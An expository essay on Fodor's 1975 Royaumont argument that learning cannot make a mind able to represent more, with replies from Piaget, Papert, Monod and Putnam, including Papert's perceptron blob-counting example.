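# Jerry Fodor at the 1975 Royaumont debate: can learning make a mind able to think more than before?

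## The Royaumont meeting and what was in dispute

In October 1975 the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget and the American linguist Noam Chomsky spent four days at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris, debating how people acquire language and knowledge. Piaget, then seventy-nine, held that children build their powers of thought in stages, through their own activity. Chomsky held that much of what an adult knows about language comes from the child's biological endowment. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), made a more sweeping claim, that no process of learning can increase what a mind is able to represent. If Fodor was right, a child can learn any number of new beliefs and new combinations of old ideas, but can never acquire a more powerful system of thought through learning, which is what Piaget believed happens in development. Opponents have been trying to refute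 Fodor's argument ever since, including Rule and Piantadosi (2025) in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*.

### The meeting and the book

The organizer, Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, had trained as a biophysicist and worked under the molecular biologist Jacques Monod at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. In Piattelli-Palmarini and Fischler's *Edgar avait raison*, a published conversation, he recalled Monod telling him that he had come to biology too late, because biologists already had the essentials, whereas nobody knew anything about the mind. With Monod and the sociologist Edgar Morin, he helped set up the Centre Royaumont pour une Science de l'Homme to bring biologists and social scientists together. The question of whether all languages share universal features came up at the centre's 1972 colloquium on the unity of mankind and led to the Piaget–Chomsky meeting of 10 to 13 October 1975.

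The guest list reflected the Centre's purpose. Besides Monod, the biologists included François Jacob, Jean-Pierre Changeux and Antoine Danchin. Piaget brought collaborators from Geneva, among them the psychologist Bärbel Inhelder and Guy Cellérier, who knew the formal methods of artificial intelligence. Seymour Papert, of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, had worked closely with Piaget's group. Dan Sperber, Scott Atran, Maurice Godelier and Gregory Bateson were anthropologists. David Premack had taught a chimpanzee to communicate with plastic tokens. Stephen Toulmin, like Fodor, was a philosopher. According to Piattelli-Palmarini (2019), in *Reflections on Piaget*, only Chomsky and the psychologist Jacques Mehler were ready for what Fodor had to say about learning.

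The English volume, Piaget, Chomsky and Piattelli-Palmarini's *Language and Learning* (1980), is a translation from the French. It is based on a transcript of the sessions and two papers that the participants received beforehand. Piattelli-Palmarini, the editor, put thirteen chapters of talks and discussion in the first part and written comments on the debate in the second. Fodor's main contribution is chapter 6, "On the Impossibility of Acquiring 'More Powerful' Structures" (pages 142 to 162). He and Chomsky return to the theme together in chapter 12, "The Inductivist Fallacy". Chapter 16 is Fodor's reply to criticisms that the philosopher Hilary Putnam wrote after the meeting.

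The editor sided with Chomsky, and his commentary around the talks shows it. Before Chomsky's second presentation, he writes that any outside comment would be "at best, redundant". He told Fischler that he and his colleagues thought at the time that Chomsky had won easily, and only later learned that Piaget's circle believed the opposite. He has since moved closer to Piaget on some points of biology, but not on Fodor's argument.

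### Piaget's stages

Piaget called his field genetic epistemology, with "genetic" referring to genesis, not genes. In *Genetic Epistemology*, Piaget (1968) described it as an attempt to explain knowledge, especially scientific knowledge, through its history, its social origins and the psychological origins of the notions it uses. At Royaumont he rejected both the empiricist view that the mind takes these notions from sensory experience and the preformationist view that they are there from the start. He accepted only that the *functioning* of intelligence is hereditary, and argued that its structures come from the way a child organizes successive actions on objects.

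The smallest unit of this account is the schema, a repeatable pattern of action. The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Jean Piaget* gives the example of a baby who grasps things and puts them in its mouth. The pattern begins with hunger, but the baby soon applies it to anything within reach and uses it to explore the world. Piaget used the term assimilation for taking a new object into an existing schema. He contrasted this with the behaviourists' association, in which a stimulus becomes linked to a response. For Piaget, a stimulus has no effect unless the child already has a schema that can assimilate it.

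From these beginnings the child goes through four stages. In the sensorimotor period, from birth to about two, intelligence consists in action. Around the age of two the child becomes able to let one thing stand for another. Piaget called this ability the semiotic function and considered language one application of it. Pre-operational thought then lasts until six or seven. Concrete operations, which include mentally reversing an action and seeing that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes, last until eleven or twelve. Formal operations, the abstract reasoning of adults, come after that. The order is fixed because each construction needs the one before. Piattelli-Palmarini describes the operations of each stage as a set that contains those of the previous stage as a proper subset, so the child keeps all its earlier abilities and gains new ones.

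The standard example of what Piaget called reflective abstraction comes from arithmetic. A child who can add can work out 4 + 4 + 4. At some point the child begins to attend to its own adding as well as the fours, and it has now added a four three times. Once the child can count these acts of adding, it has what it needs to form a new operation, three times four, with one place for the size of the group and another for the number of repetitions. The child abstracts from its own operations rather than from the objects, and regroups those operations at a higher level, implicitly at first and explicitly later.

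Equilibration, the tendency of a system of thought to repair its own gaps and conflicts, drives the process. In its simplest form, it brings superficially different cases under one scheme, as when a child comes to treat speed along a line and speed of rotation as relations of the same kind. At a higher level, partial systems are coordinated so that each operation has an inverse to balance it. At the highest level, the child integrates the parts into a new whole that is richer than what it replaces. Piaget called such equilibration *majorante*, or accretive, because the system settles into a wider balance instead of returning to its old one.

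Piaget wanted this much from development because he refused to believe that random mutation could produce structures with logical necessity, such as the necessity that three times four equals twelve. He therefore placed necessity at the end of the construction, with no hereditary programme behind it. In *Language and Learning*, a critical notice of the book, Marras (1983) objected that "logical necessity" is the wrong name for what equilibration produces, since the conclusions a child comes to see as unavoidable are unavoidable only relative to a theory the child holds. The objection has force, because someone can feel that something must be so and still be mistaken.

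The ages at which children reach Piaget's stages matter less here than textbooks might suggest. The essay *Jean Piaget's Genetic Epistemology* compares the importance Piaget gave to stages with the importance Thomas Jefferson gave to holding political office. Fodor's challenge concerns how a child moves from one stage to a more powerful one, so it would stand even if every age boundary shifted by two years or became gradual.

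### Chomsky's initial state

Chomsky's picture has fewer moving parts. As Chomsky (1980), in *Initial States and Steady States*, set it out at the meeting, human beings share an initial state, written S₀, which is prior to all experience. In a given domain such as language a person passes through a series of states and arrives at a steady state, S_s, which afterwards changes only at the margins; for language this happens around puberty. One can then treat the initial state as a function. Its input is the person's experience and its output is the steady state:

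S₀(experience) = S_s

Chomsky calls this function the learning theory for human language. To find out what it contains, one looks for features of the adult's knowledge that the child had little or no evidence for.

Chomsky's simplest case concerns English questions. Moving "is" to the front of "The man is tall" gives "Is the man tall?". Two rules fit that example: move the leftmost "is", or move the "is" that follows the subject. They give different results for "The man who is tall is sad". The leftmost rule produces the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is sad?", while the subject rule produces the correct "Is the man who is tall sad?". Chomsky said that children never try the leftmost rule, even though it looks like the easier guess. It requires only the order of the words, while the subject rule requires the learner to treat "the man who is tall" as a unit. He concluded that the preference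 for rules that depend on such units belongs to S₀.

At Royaumont he made the claim about children's mistakes without documenting it. Piattelli-Palmarini cites later work by Neil Smith and Stephen Crain that finds the preference at age three, the earliest age at which it can be tested, though a three-year-old has already heard a great deal of speech. Premack raised a complication at the meeting. His chimpanzee, Sarah, had learned to add a plural token in sentences where two fruit names came before the verb, so she might have learned either "add it when there are two words" or "add it when the subject is plural". When given the two-word subjects "red apple" and "orange grape", she added the token only for the second, which names two fruits. If one ape can prefer the grammatical feature to the physical one, the preference may not be unique to human language.

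Chomsky also doubted that there is a general theory of learning. He compared the idea to a general theory of how organs grow. Such a theory exists at the level of the cell, but nobody expects another, between cell biology and the study of particular organs, to cover both hearts and livers. He expected separate learning theories for separate domains and species. He granted that nobody can prove general developmental mechanisms don't exist, and asked their defenders for a proposal explicit enough to test. Chomsky said that Patrick Suppes at Stanford had made such a proposal, and had shown that his statistical model of learning could reach only a kind of grammar too weak for any human language.

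Piaget and Chomsky had more in common than the debate suggested. Dechauffour points out in *Going back to Royaumont* that both treated thought and language as biological matters open to scientific study. Chomsky's case against Piaget was therefore largely empirical. It concerned language in particular and relied on facts about what children say, and a good enough theory of sensorimotor development could in principle have overturned it. Fodor argued instead from what learning is, so his case did not depend on which grammatical rules children try.

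### Fodor and the language of thought

In 1975 Fodor was forty and taught in the philosophy and psychology departments at MIT, where Chomsky was a colleague. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, he had already made his name, alongside Chomsky and Putnam, as a critic of behaviourism, which sought to explain what people do without reference to inner mental states. He published *The Language of Thought* that same year. Niyogi and Snedeker (2005), in their introduction to a symposium on these questions, trace the core of his Royaumont argument to that book.

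Its central thesis is that thinking is computation over inner representations built like sentences. These representations have a syntax, and their meaning depends on the meanings of their parts and how the parts are arranged, so the thought that John loves Mary differs from the thought that Mary loves John. Suppose someone believes that if John ran, Mary swam, and then comes to believe that John ran. A mechanism that responds only to the shapes of these inner sentences can produce the belief that Mary swam. The inference is rational and preserves truth, even though the mechanism needs no access to what the symbols mean. Alan Turing had shown that a machine can work this way, and Fodor proposed that minds do too.

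On this view, a mind has a stock of symbols and rules for combining them, so one can ask precise questions about what it is able to think. A *concept* here is a mental representation that can occur in thoughts, such as RED or CARBURETOR (capitals mark the concept as opposed to the word). A *complex* concept is one that the mind has built from others by rules of combination, as it builds BROWN COW from BROWN and COW. A *primitive* concept has no other concepts of the same mind as parts. The form of the English word doesn't determine whether a concept is complex or primitive. CARBURETOR is complex in a mind that builds it from DEVICE, FUEL, AIR and so on, but primitive in a mind that has it without building it from other concepts.

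The *expressive power* of a system of representation is the range of things it can state. One system is stronger than another if it can state everything the other can and something more. Someone who has the concepts BROWN and COW and thinks of a brown cow for the first time has a new thought but no new expressive power, because they already had the means to form it. Even a new primitive concept may add no power, if it only abbreviates a compound the person could already form, as BACHELOR might abbreviate UNMARRIED MAN.

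Arithmetic again gives an example of a real difference in expressive power. A language with addition, equality and the ordinary logical words, of the kind the logician Mojżesz Presburger studied in 1929, can define "triple of *n*" as *n* + *n* + *n*, and likewise any other fixed multiple. But no formula of the language defines the product of two arbitrary numbers or the set of primes. Adding a symbol for multiplication makes both expressible, so the resulting language is stronger in the strict sense.

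A learner's *hypothesis space* is the set of all hypotheses it can represent, whether or not it has considered them yet. In a guessing game where someone sorts cards into two piles by a secret rule, a player equipped with RED, SQUARE, AND and NOT has "red and not square" in the hypothesis space before the first card appears, even if the player doesn't think of it until the fortieth. A rule about prime numbers of dots is outside that space. Niyogi and Snedeker ask separately whether a child can acquire a new primitive, a more expressive system, or a larger hypothesis space. These questions can have different answers, as the case of BACHELOR shows, but a child who moved up a stage as Piaget described it would have to gain expressive power and, with it, a larger hypothesis space.

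According to the abstract of the chapter *Fodor and the innateness of all (Basic) concepts*, Fodor complained that Piaget had the learner forming hypotheses and revising them against experience, but did not explain where the concepts in the hypotheses come from. A Piagetian might object to this description, since Piaget himself wrote of action and balance rather than hypotheses, but the difficulty remains in either vocabulary. Consider again the child who can add but not yet multiply. If the child can already represent the idea of repeating an operation a given number of times, then multiplication is a complex concept for the child, and working it out brings no new power. If the child cannot represent that idea, the next stage really is stronger, but the child cannot frame the thought that "three times four" means adding a four three times, and so has nothing to check against the worked examples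 on the blackboard. Reflective abstraction and equilibration are names for the passage from the weaker stage to the stronger one. Fodor wanted to know what happens in that passage, and how a learner could make it by *learning*.

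## Fodor's argument, premise by premise

Someone who opens the refrigerator and finds no milk comes to believe that the milk has run out. They must already have had the concept MILK, because looking inside only settled what they believed about milk. Fodor called this *belief fixation*, the process by which experience settles which of the available hypotheses a learner accepts. *Concept acquisition* is coming to have a new concept, by whatever means. In his talk in Piattelli-Palmarini's volume, "Fixation of Belief and Concept Acquisition", Fodor complained that psychologists kept offering theories of belief fixation as if they explained concept acquisition.

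The linguist Norbert Hornstein, who defends Fodor, quotes the main passages in *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014). Fodor thought that "the very idea of concept learning is confused" (page 143). The theories of learning he knew of were "essentially inductive logics" (page 144). They describe how evidence should raise or lower a learner's confidence in hypotheses it already has. None explained where the concepts in those hypotheses come from.

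### Learning what "miv" means

Fodor illustrated this with the kind of concept-learning experiment that psychologists had long run. An experimenter shows someone cards, and the person has to say which are "miv", a word Fodor made up. In Hornstein's version in *Fodor on Concepts* (2013), the person gets a cookie for a right answer and a bolt of lightning for a wrong one. Suppose that "miv" means red and round. The learner has to find this out by trying hypotheses of the form "a card is miv if and only if it is …" and filling in the blank.

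If the cards differ only in colour (red or green) and shape (round or square), there are four kinds of card. Any meaning for "miv" has to include or exclude each kind, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible concepts. They include "red", "not round", "red or round", and the useless "every card" and "no card". Piaget's followers knew this number well because his logic of two propositions has the same sixteen possibilities, which the textbook chapter *Unit 3* tabulates.

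Each time the learner sees a new kind of card with its label, half of the remaining concepts drop out. After three kinds, the sixteen have gone down to eight, then four, then two:

| Kind of card | Label | "Red and round" | "Red if and only if round" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | miv | miv | miv |
| Red, square | not miv | not miv | not miv |
| Green, round | not miv | not miv | not miv |
| Green, square | not yet seen | not miv | miv |

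A green square would decide between the last two. A learner who has to answer before seeing one will probably pick "red and round" because it seems simpler. The cards so far fit both equally well, so the learner must have brought that preference to the task, along with the sixteen hypotheses.

By the end, the learner has found out which cards people call "miv". But it could think about red round cards before the experiment began.

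Suppose that "miv" means small, and that the learner has no way of representing size. Its eyes may well respond differently to large and small cards, but it can't use the difference in a hypothesis. With a third feature there are eight kinds of card and 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. The learner can state only the sixteen that ignore size, and "small" is among the other 240. It may see two cards that it can describe only as red and round, one of which earns a cookie and the other a bolt of lightning. If large and small cards are equally common within each combination of colour and shape, each of its sixteen hypotheses will be right exactly half the time, however long the game lasts. The learner may work out that all its hypotheses are bad, but it can't replace them with the right one. A learner who can represent size needs to see each of the eight kinds only once to identify the concept.

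### The three premises

In general form, the argument goes like this:

(1) Learning a concept is forming and confirming a hypothesis about what falls under it.

(2) To form a hypothesis, the learner must be able to represent it.

(3) A correct hypothesis must use something equivalent in meaning to the concept being learned.

Therefore, the learner could already express the concept, and learning it adds no expressive power.

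Fodor supported (1) by saying that nobody had an alternative. "The inductive theory of learning is the only one we've got", he said at Royaumont (page 147). This describes the state of psychology, and a new theory could make it false. Papert raises a similar worry about Chomsky in his chapter in the same volume, *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*. He thought Chomsky judged some structures unlearnable because Chomsky's picture of learning was too simple.

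Rejecting (1) isn't enough to rescue Piaget, though. *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005) includes a talk by the psychologist Jean Mandler, who denied that babies form their first concepts by testing hypotheses. She thinks they attend to what they see and redescribe it in a simpler form, using a vocabulary of about sixteen innate primitives concerning space and motion, such as CONTAINER, CONTACT and START-OF-PATH. On her account, a baby's first concept of an animal is of something that starts moving without being touched, moves rhythmically, and responds to other things from a distance. If Mandler is right, (1) is false of infants. But their concept ANIMAL combines things they could already represent, so forming it doesn't increase their expressive power.

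Few people dispute (2) as long as "able to represent" doesn't mean "has already thought of". The philosopher Pierre Jacob, in *Could preschoolers learn to reason deductively?*, illustrates it with "grue", a word Nelson Goodman invented for things that are green before a certain date or blue after it. Hardly anyone has considered that hypothesis before hearing of Goodman, but people can form it if and only if they have GREEN, BLUE, OR and the idea of a date.

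For two concepts to be "equivalent in meaning" in (3), as Piattelli-Palmarini puts it, they must apply to the same things because of what they mean, and not by coincidence. Suppose a careless experimenter uses a deck in which all the red round cards are small and all the others large. A learner who can't represent size may then decide that "miv" means red and round, and sort the whole deck without a mistake. It still hasn't learned the concept SMALL, as the first small green card from another deck would show. Once the learner has a hypothesis that does meet the requirement, it can express the concept it was supposed to be acquiring.

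One could relax (3) and ask only that the hypothesis pick out the same things. This would weaken the conclusion about concepts but leave the one about expressive power much the same. Amini (2023), in *Fodor on Concepts and Language*, describes Fodor's argument in *The Language of Thought* this way, as the claim that nobody can learn a language whose predicates pick out sets of things that their existing system of representation cannot pick out. None of the sixteen hypotheses about colour and shape picks out the small cards from a full deck, so the learner cannot form the right hypothesis on either version of (3).

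Critics disagree about which premise is at fault. Deigan (2021), in *Don't Trust Fodor's Guide in Monte Carlo*, starts his reconstruction from something close to (1) and argues that people can learn concepts by testing hypotheses without circularity. On that view, the error comes later in the argument.

### From "and" to "all"

Colour and size make the argument easy to follow, but Piaget was interested in logic and mathematics, where a new stage is supposed to bring new forms of reasoning. So take a child who can name particular cards, describe their features, and use AND, OR and NOT, but who has neither ALL nor SOME. (A child with SOME and NOT could build ALL, because "all the cards are red" means the same as "it is not the case that some card is not red".)

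If there are three cards on the table, called *a*, *b* and *c*, this child hardly needs ALL. The child can use "*a* is red and *b* is red and *c* is red" instead, as long as the child assumes there are no other cards. For any finite list of named objects, a long enough series of statements joined by "and" can replace "all".

That stops working when the list is open, as it would be if a factory went on printing cards for ever. Suppose some sentence in the child's language meant the same as "all the cards are red". The sentence has a finite length, so it mentions only finitely many cards. If every card is red, the sentence is true. If one card it doesn't mention then changes colour, the sentence is still true, since it concerns only the other cards, but not all the cards are red. So the two can't have meant the same. This holds for any sentence the child can form, which makes the language with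 ALL stronger in the strict sense.

According to (1), to learn ALL the child would have to confirm a hypothesis of the form "'all Fs are G' is true if and only if …". If it fills the blank with a long conjunction, the hypothesis is wrong. To fill it correctly, it would have to say that every F is G, which it can't do without ALL. As Piattelli-Palmarini says, however often someone observes that this A is a B and that this other A is a B, they will not get to "all As are Bs" unless they already have the means of generalizing.

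The example is schematic, and Fodor's point doesn't depend on real children ever lacking ALL. It would apply to any two of Piaget's stages if the later one were more powerful. Fodor objected to the claim that children get from one stage to the next by learning. Hornstein stresses that Fodor had no objection to a series of ever stronger stages.

### What Fodor allowed

A mind can still change in several ways, such as by combining concepts it already has into a complex one like BROWN COW. According to Japola-DesVergnes (2013), Fodor held in 1975 and 1980 that such complex concepts can be learned. He later withdrew this concession. Margolis and Laurence (2011), in *Learning Matters*, describe him as arguing in his book *LOT 2* that nobody can learn even a complex concept.

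A mind may also become more powerful by maturing. Chomsky suggested at the meeting that cognitive development might consist of specialized hardware maturing in succession, much as a body goes through puberty. A child whose brain grew the capacity for ALL at six would have a stronger system of thought at seven than at five. Fodor's argument gives no reason to doubt that this could happen, since the child would have gained the capacity by maturing rather than by learning.

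Triggering is more easily confused with learning, because it depends on experience. A newly hatched duckling follows the first suitable moving thing it sees and treats it as its mother from then on. Seeing the thing causes the attachment, but the duckling hasn't weighed any evidence. Similarly, an experience may make a concept available without being evidence for it. Perhaps seeing a large card beside a small one makes SMALL available to a learner who couldn't represent size before. The same two cards can serve as evidence that "miv" means small only after SMALL has become available.

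Fodor allowed that a mind could gain new concepts by accident. Piattelli-Palmarini reports him joking that you might acquire them by falling on your head. In a serious version of this idea, a mind produces new primitive concepts at random and keeps the ones that fit its experience. Piattelli-Palmarini thinks such guesses would almost always be wrong, and that any success would be luck rather than learning. Some readers will see this as partly a dispute about the word "learning". A mind that worked this way would gain expressive power, and experience would help determine which new concepts it kept. But experience would play no part in producing them, and Piaget wanted a process that leads a child to the next stage with some regularity, which luck would not provide.

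Finally, there might be a kind of learning that nobody has thought of yet. Piattelli-Palmarini recalls Fodor concluding that if stronger concepts do come from learning, it must be learning so different from anything yet imagined that nobody knows what it would be like. A Piagetian could reply that equilibration is this kind of learning, but would then have to explain it in enough detail for others to see how the new concept comes from the old ones.

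### Is CARBURETOR innate?

Fodor is better known for a much stronger claim, that people are born with most of the concepts that single words express, including CARBURETOR. Rule and Piantadosi call this radical concept nativism, and it is the view whose end they announce. It doesn't follow from (1) to (3). If CARBURETOR is complex, a person can build it from simpler concepts, and only those need to be in place beforehand. To reach the stronger claim Fodor needed another premise:

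(4) Few of the concepts that single words express are built from other concepts.

Fodor listed this as a separate step when he summarized his old argument at the 2005 symposium, and he said that much of the discussion over the years had been about it.

The background to (4) is the programme of John Locke and later empiricists, who hoped to show that all our concepts come from a small stock of sensory ones, such as colours and shapes, through combinations with AND, OR and NOT. Piattelli-Palmarini lists BUY, SELL and TYPEWRITER among the concepts that defeated this programme. Selling someone a book for a banknote can look just like exchanging gifts. A typewriter can have any colour and almost any shape, and it is a typewriter because of what people use it for. Fodor called the failure of this programme "probably the most important result" of two centuries of work on the mind (page 268).

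But even if Locke's programme failed completely, (4) wouldn't follow. Locke tried to define words in terms of *sensory* concepts, and definitions might work better if they started from a richer stock that includes, say, CAUSE, PERSON and WANT. So Fodor also had to argue against definitions in general, which he did mostly case by case. He had seen them go wrong in the 1960s, when he and Jerrold Katz tried to analyse the meanings of words into trees of features. Hornstein recalls that the tree for "cat" would contain general features such as being an animal and then, at the very end, the feature CAT.

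Not everyone accepts that definitions are hopeless. A commenter on Hornstein's 2014 post sketched a definition of "phone" in the style of the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who explains words using a small set of very simple ones. Phones are things that people make; two people who have them can say things to each other when they are very far apart; and this can't happen when the things are not connected to a network. The last condition excludes walkie-talkies. The analysis is unfinished, since "network" and "connected" would need definitions of their own, but it gets much further than a list of colours and shapes. Another objection, made in a comment on the 2013 post, concerns plants. People who live off the land distinguish the local species wherever they are. It would be very surprising if an inborn set of plant concepts, which presumably evolved in a small part of Africa, happened to match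 the species of Australia.

Even with (4), Fodor would have shown only that most word-sized concepts are *unlearned*. He said himself in 2005 that this doesn't make them innate, because a concept might arise through triggering or some similar process. Japola-DesVergnes argues that Fodor's account of the mind commits him to innate mechanisms, while leaving open whether any concepts are innate. Fodor was less careful at Royaumont, where he spoke of the environment as selecting "among the innately specified concepts" (page 151) and said that belief fixation assumes "the most radical possible nativism" (page 152).

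Much of the outrage over CARBURETOR depends on what "innate" means. Another commenter points out that Louis XIV did not have the concept SMARTPHONE, though he would presumably have acquired it if he had been born recently. If "innate" means only that humans can acquire the concept and cats cannot, then SMARTPHONE is innate, and the claim is not shocking. If it means that the concept was already present but dormant in Louis XIV's mind, then Fodor's premises don't establish it.

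### A tautology with consequences

Chomsky and Fodor present the problem together in chapter 12 of the volume, "The Inductivist Fallacy". The fallacy is to suppose that induction can supply the concepts it works with. Both men regarded the correction as close to a tautology. Induction requires a set of hypotheses to choose from, and a mind with no structure would have no reason to prefer "red and round" to any other guess. Chomsky added that recognizing a tautology isn't enough, and that one also has to see "its import" (page 262).

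They could call it a tautology because their opponents already accepted it, at least in principle. In Fodor's summary, David Hume thought that people learn complex concepts, and took it as obvious that primitive ones are innate. Hornstein adds that the philosopher W. V. Quine, who was skeptical of innate ideas, agreed that learning needs some built-in sense of which things are similar. Amy Perfors, a critic of Fodor, has called his point "true but trivial". Hornstein replies that Fodor had been saying it was trivial all along.

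This makes "Is anything innate?" a poor question to argue about. Empiricists and their opponents disagree about how rich the initial stock is and whether it is entirely sensory, and evidence can bear on both questions. The consequence was more awkward for Piaget, who wanted learners to start with little and end with much more. In Fodor's picture the mind is "a closed system proposing hypotheses to the world" (page 152), and the world can only select among them. Hornstein compares this with the history of immunology. Some biologists once thought that an invading substance shapes the antibody like a mould. In fact, the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies in advance, and the invading substance causes the ones that happen to fit to multiply. Jacob and Monod, who attended the debate, would have recognized this kind of explanation.

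Only part of this is a tautology, however. It is hard to deny that if learning consists in testing hypotheses, it can't provide the means of stating them. But premise (1), that all learning consists in testing hypotheses, is a claim about minds and could turn out to be false.

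## The replies of Piaget, Papert, Monod and Putnam

Papert opened the discussion of Fodor's talk, and Piaget and Monod joined in. Putnam wrote his reply after the meeting. The four object mainly to premise (1), that learning a concept means forming and confirming a hypothesis about it, and to premise (4), that few word-sized concepts have other concepts as parts.

### Piaget on structures and their history

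Piattelli-Palmarini quotes Piaget as saying, "There is no genesis without structures, there are no structures without genesis" (page 150). In the first half, Piaget conceded to Fodor that a child never builds from nothing. In the second, he denied that the starting point already contains what comes later, because he thought every structure had developed out of an earlier one. He called this view a "dynamic Kantism". Like Kant, he thought the mind supplies the forms in which it understands experience, but he thought those forms develop.

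Piaget disputes premise (1). He holds that a child goes from adding to multiplying by reorganizing its own activity, rather than by making a guess about multiplication and then looking for evidence.

Piaget had argued at the start of the meeting that innateness only pushes the problem back. If children inherit their mental structures, we still have to explain where their ancestors got them, and so on back to the protozoa. Chomsky answered that protozoa have no eyes or arms either, and nobody doubts that genes are responsible for those. He said the evolution of language was unexplained but not "inexplicable". Fodor can use the same reply, because his argument is about learning, and a species can evolve a more powerful mind without any of its members learning one.

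Mathematics looks like a better case for Piaget, because it changes much faster than people evolve. In his lectures on genetic epistemology, Piaget (1968) pointed out that Georg Cantor built his theory of infinite sets on one-to-one correspondence, an operation already part of Cantor's thinking. Pairing 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on gives every whole number its own even partner and leaves no even number over, so in Cantor's sense there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. A child who puts one spoon beside each bowl uses the same operation. Piaget's other example was Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians who traced all of mathematics to three "mother structures", concerning algebra, order and topology. Some of them revised this picture after Samuel Eilenberg and Saunders Mac Lane introduced categories, which combine collections of objects with the functions between them.

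Neither example shows what Piaget needs to show, that learning can make a mind able to think more than before. If Cantor already had the idea of pairing, then AS MANY AS, applied to infinite sets, is a complex concept that he built from it. Mathematicians can also define groups, orderings and topologies in the language of set theory, which adds only a symbol for membership to ordinary logic. Anyone who had that language could have defined a group before anyone thought to do so. A surprising amount of mathematics can be built from so little, but it is built by combining concepts that are already available. Fodor's harder question is how anyone came to have the concept of membership, or ALL, in the first place.

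In chapter 10 of Piattelli-Palmarini's volume, the psychologist Norbert Bischof addressed Piaget's doubt that random mutation could produce logical necessity. On Piaget's reasoning, Bischof said, a brain produced by chance should manage only something like "2 + 2 ≈ 3.98". But this assumes that a thought is a kind of picture of the brain, with the same imperfections. Bischof suggested that a frog, if one could ask it, would probably describe all flies as perfectly round, because its visual system doesn't use information about which way a fly is facing. So an imperfect creature can have exact ideas. This removes an objection to Fodor's conclusion but doesn't support his premises.

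Piaget had not given Fodor a mechanism by which a mind could acquire a more powerful structure. *On the impossibility of acquiring more powerful structures* (1986) tries to supply one, arguing that Fodor considered only ways of combining what a learner already has, and that a neural system can also organize itself into a more powerful structure. Fodor could accept this but deny that it is learning, as he did with maturation. Piattelli-Palmarini returned to the debate in *Ever since Language and Learning* (1994) and thought that newer findings about language and evolution had vindicated Fodor's argument. Those findings do count against Piaget's view of where language comes from, but they don't show that all learning is hypothesis testing.

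### Papert's blob counter

In *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*, Papert brought an actual learning machine into the debate, the perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt had invented. It has a retina, like a grid of pixels, onto which someone projects a black figure. Each of its many detectors covers only a tiny region, never the whole figure, and gives 1 or 0 for a fixed yes-or-no question about that region, such as whether any pixel there is black. A central unit multiplies each result by a weight, adds up the products, and gives "yes" if the sum is above a threshold.

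The machine learns by being told whether its answers are right, and it changes its weights after each mistake. In the usual procedure, if the answer should have been "yes", it raises the weight of every detector that gave 1, and if the answer should have been "no", it lowers those weights. This could teach it to tell squares from triangles, since detectors for angles other than right angles would soon acquire large weights.

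Counting separate blobs seems much harder, because two distant black patches might or might not join up somewhere else on the retina. Papert pointed out that a theorem of the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler makes it possible. For a figure made of pixels, the theorem gives:

corners − edges + squares = blobs − holes

A corner or edge that several pixels share counts only once.

| Figure | Corners | Edges | Squares | Total | Blobs | Holes |
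|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pixels side by side | 6 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two separate pixels | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Ring of eight pixels | 16 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The ring and a separate pixel | 20 | 28 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Small detectors can do all of this counting. A corner belongs to the figure if at least one of the four pixels around it is black, and an edge does if at least one of the two pixels beside it is. If every corner and single-pixel detector has a weight of +1 and every edge detector has a weight of −1, the weighted sum is the number of blobs minus the number of holes. If there are no holes, a threshold of 1.5 separates one blob from two or more. Minsky and Papert (1967) note in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* that training a perceptron will find weights that work if any exist, so nobody has to set them by hand.

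Papert then imagined an investigator who has the complete wiring diagram but has never heard of Euler's theorem. The investigator would find nothing in the diagram that looks like number, and might conclude that part of the diagram was missing. Papert thought number was innate in the machine in some senses of "innate" but not in others, and that psychologists needed better terms.

### When the figures have holes

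In the last row of the table, the ring and the separate pixel make two blobs, but their total is 1, the same as for a single pixel (4 − 4 + 1). No threshold on this total can therefore tell the two pictures apart.

Piattelli-Palmarini's retelling overlooks holes. He describes the same theorem in terms of angles. If you go once round the outside of a blob, you turn through a total of 360 degrees, whatever its shape, so *n* blobs give *n* times 360. He concludes that the machine can decide whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. But the border of a hole turns the other way and cancels out a blob, so the total doesn't show whether the figure is connected.

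Other detectors would not help for long. Minsky and Papert had proved this eight years before Royaumont, and one of their examples is small enough to check by hand. Draw four black bars, each four pixels wide and one pixel high, one above another with a one-pixel gap between them. The figure is connected only if each of the three gaps has at least one black pixel in it. Now fill in six pixels in two different ways:

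- four in the first gap, one in the second and one in the third, which connects all the bars;
- three in the first gap, three in the second and none in the third, which leaves the last bar separate.

Both ways give six pairs of added pixels in the same gap and nine pairs in different gaps. A perceptron whose detectors cover at most two pixels, and which gives the same weight to detectors of the same type, therefore gets the same sum for both figures. Varying the weights within a type doesn't help, because if some set of weights worked, so would its average over all the ways of shuffling pixels within the gaps and swapping the gaps, and that average gives detectors of the same type the same weight. Minsky and Papert prove more generally that, for any fixed limit on how many pixels each detector may cover, no perceptron within that limit can decide connectedness on a large enough retina.

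Papert's machine learns the number of blobs minus the number of holes. This equals the number of blobs only if the trainer never shows it a hole. The machine is like the learner with the careless deck, who sorts every card correctly by "red and round" even though "miv" means small.

### Did the machine have the concept all along?

Papert said that if you list the structures and notions of an adult mind and ask which of them are innate, "the answer will be none", because each grew out of a very different precursor. He thought Piaget's great achievement was finding the intermediate steps on the way to number, and that it would hardly matter if some of these steps proved to be innate. Number also looks much easier to learn under some definitions than under others. Giuseppe Peano's definition starts from a first number and the operation of going on to the next. Papert thought children learn more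 readily by the route he credited to Bourbaki and Piaget, which involves pairing off the members of sets. He said Peano was right as a mathematician but "wrong as a developmentalist", and suggested that the same might be true of Chomsky. Chomsky asked to be shown even a remote connection between Bourbaki's work and the rules of grammar.

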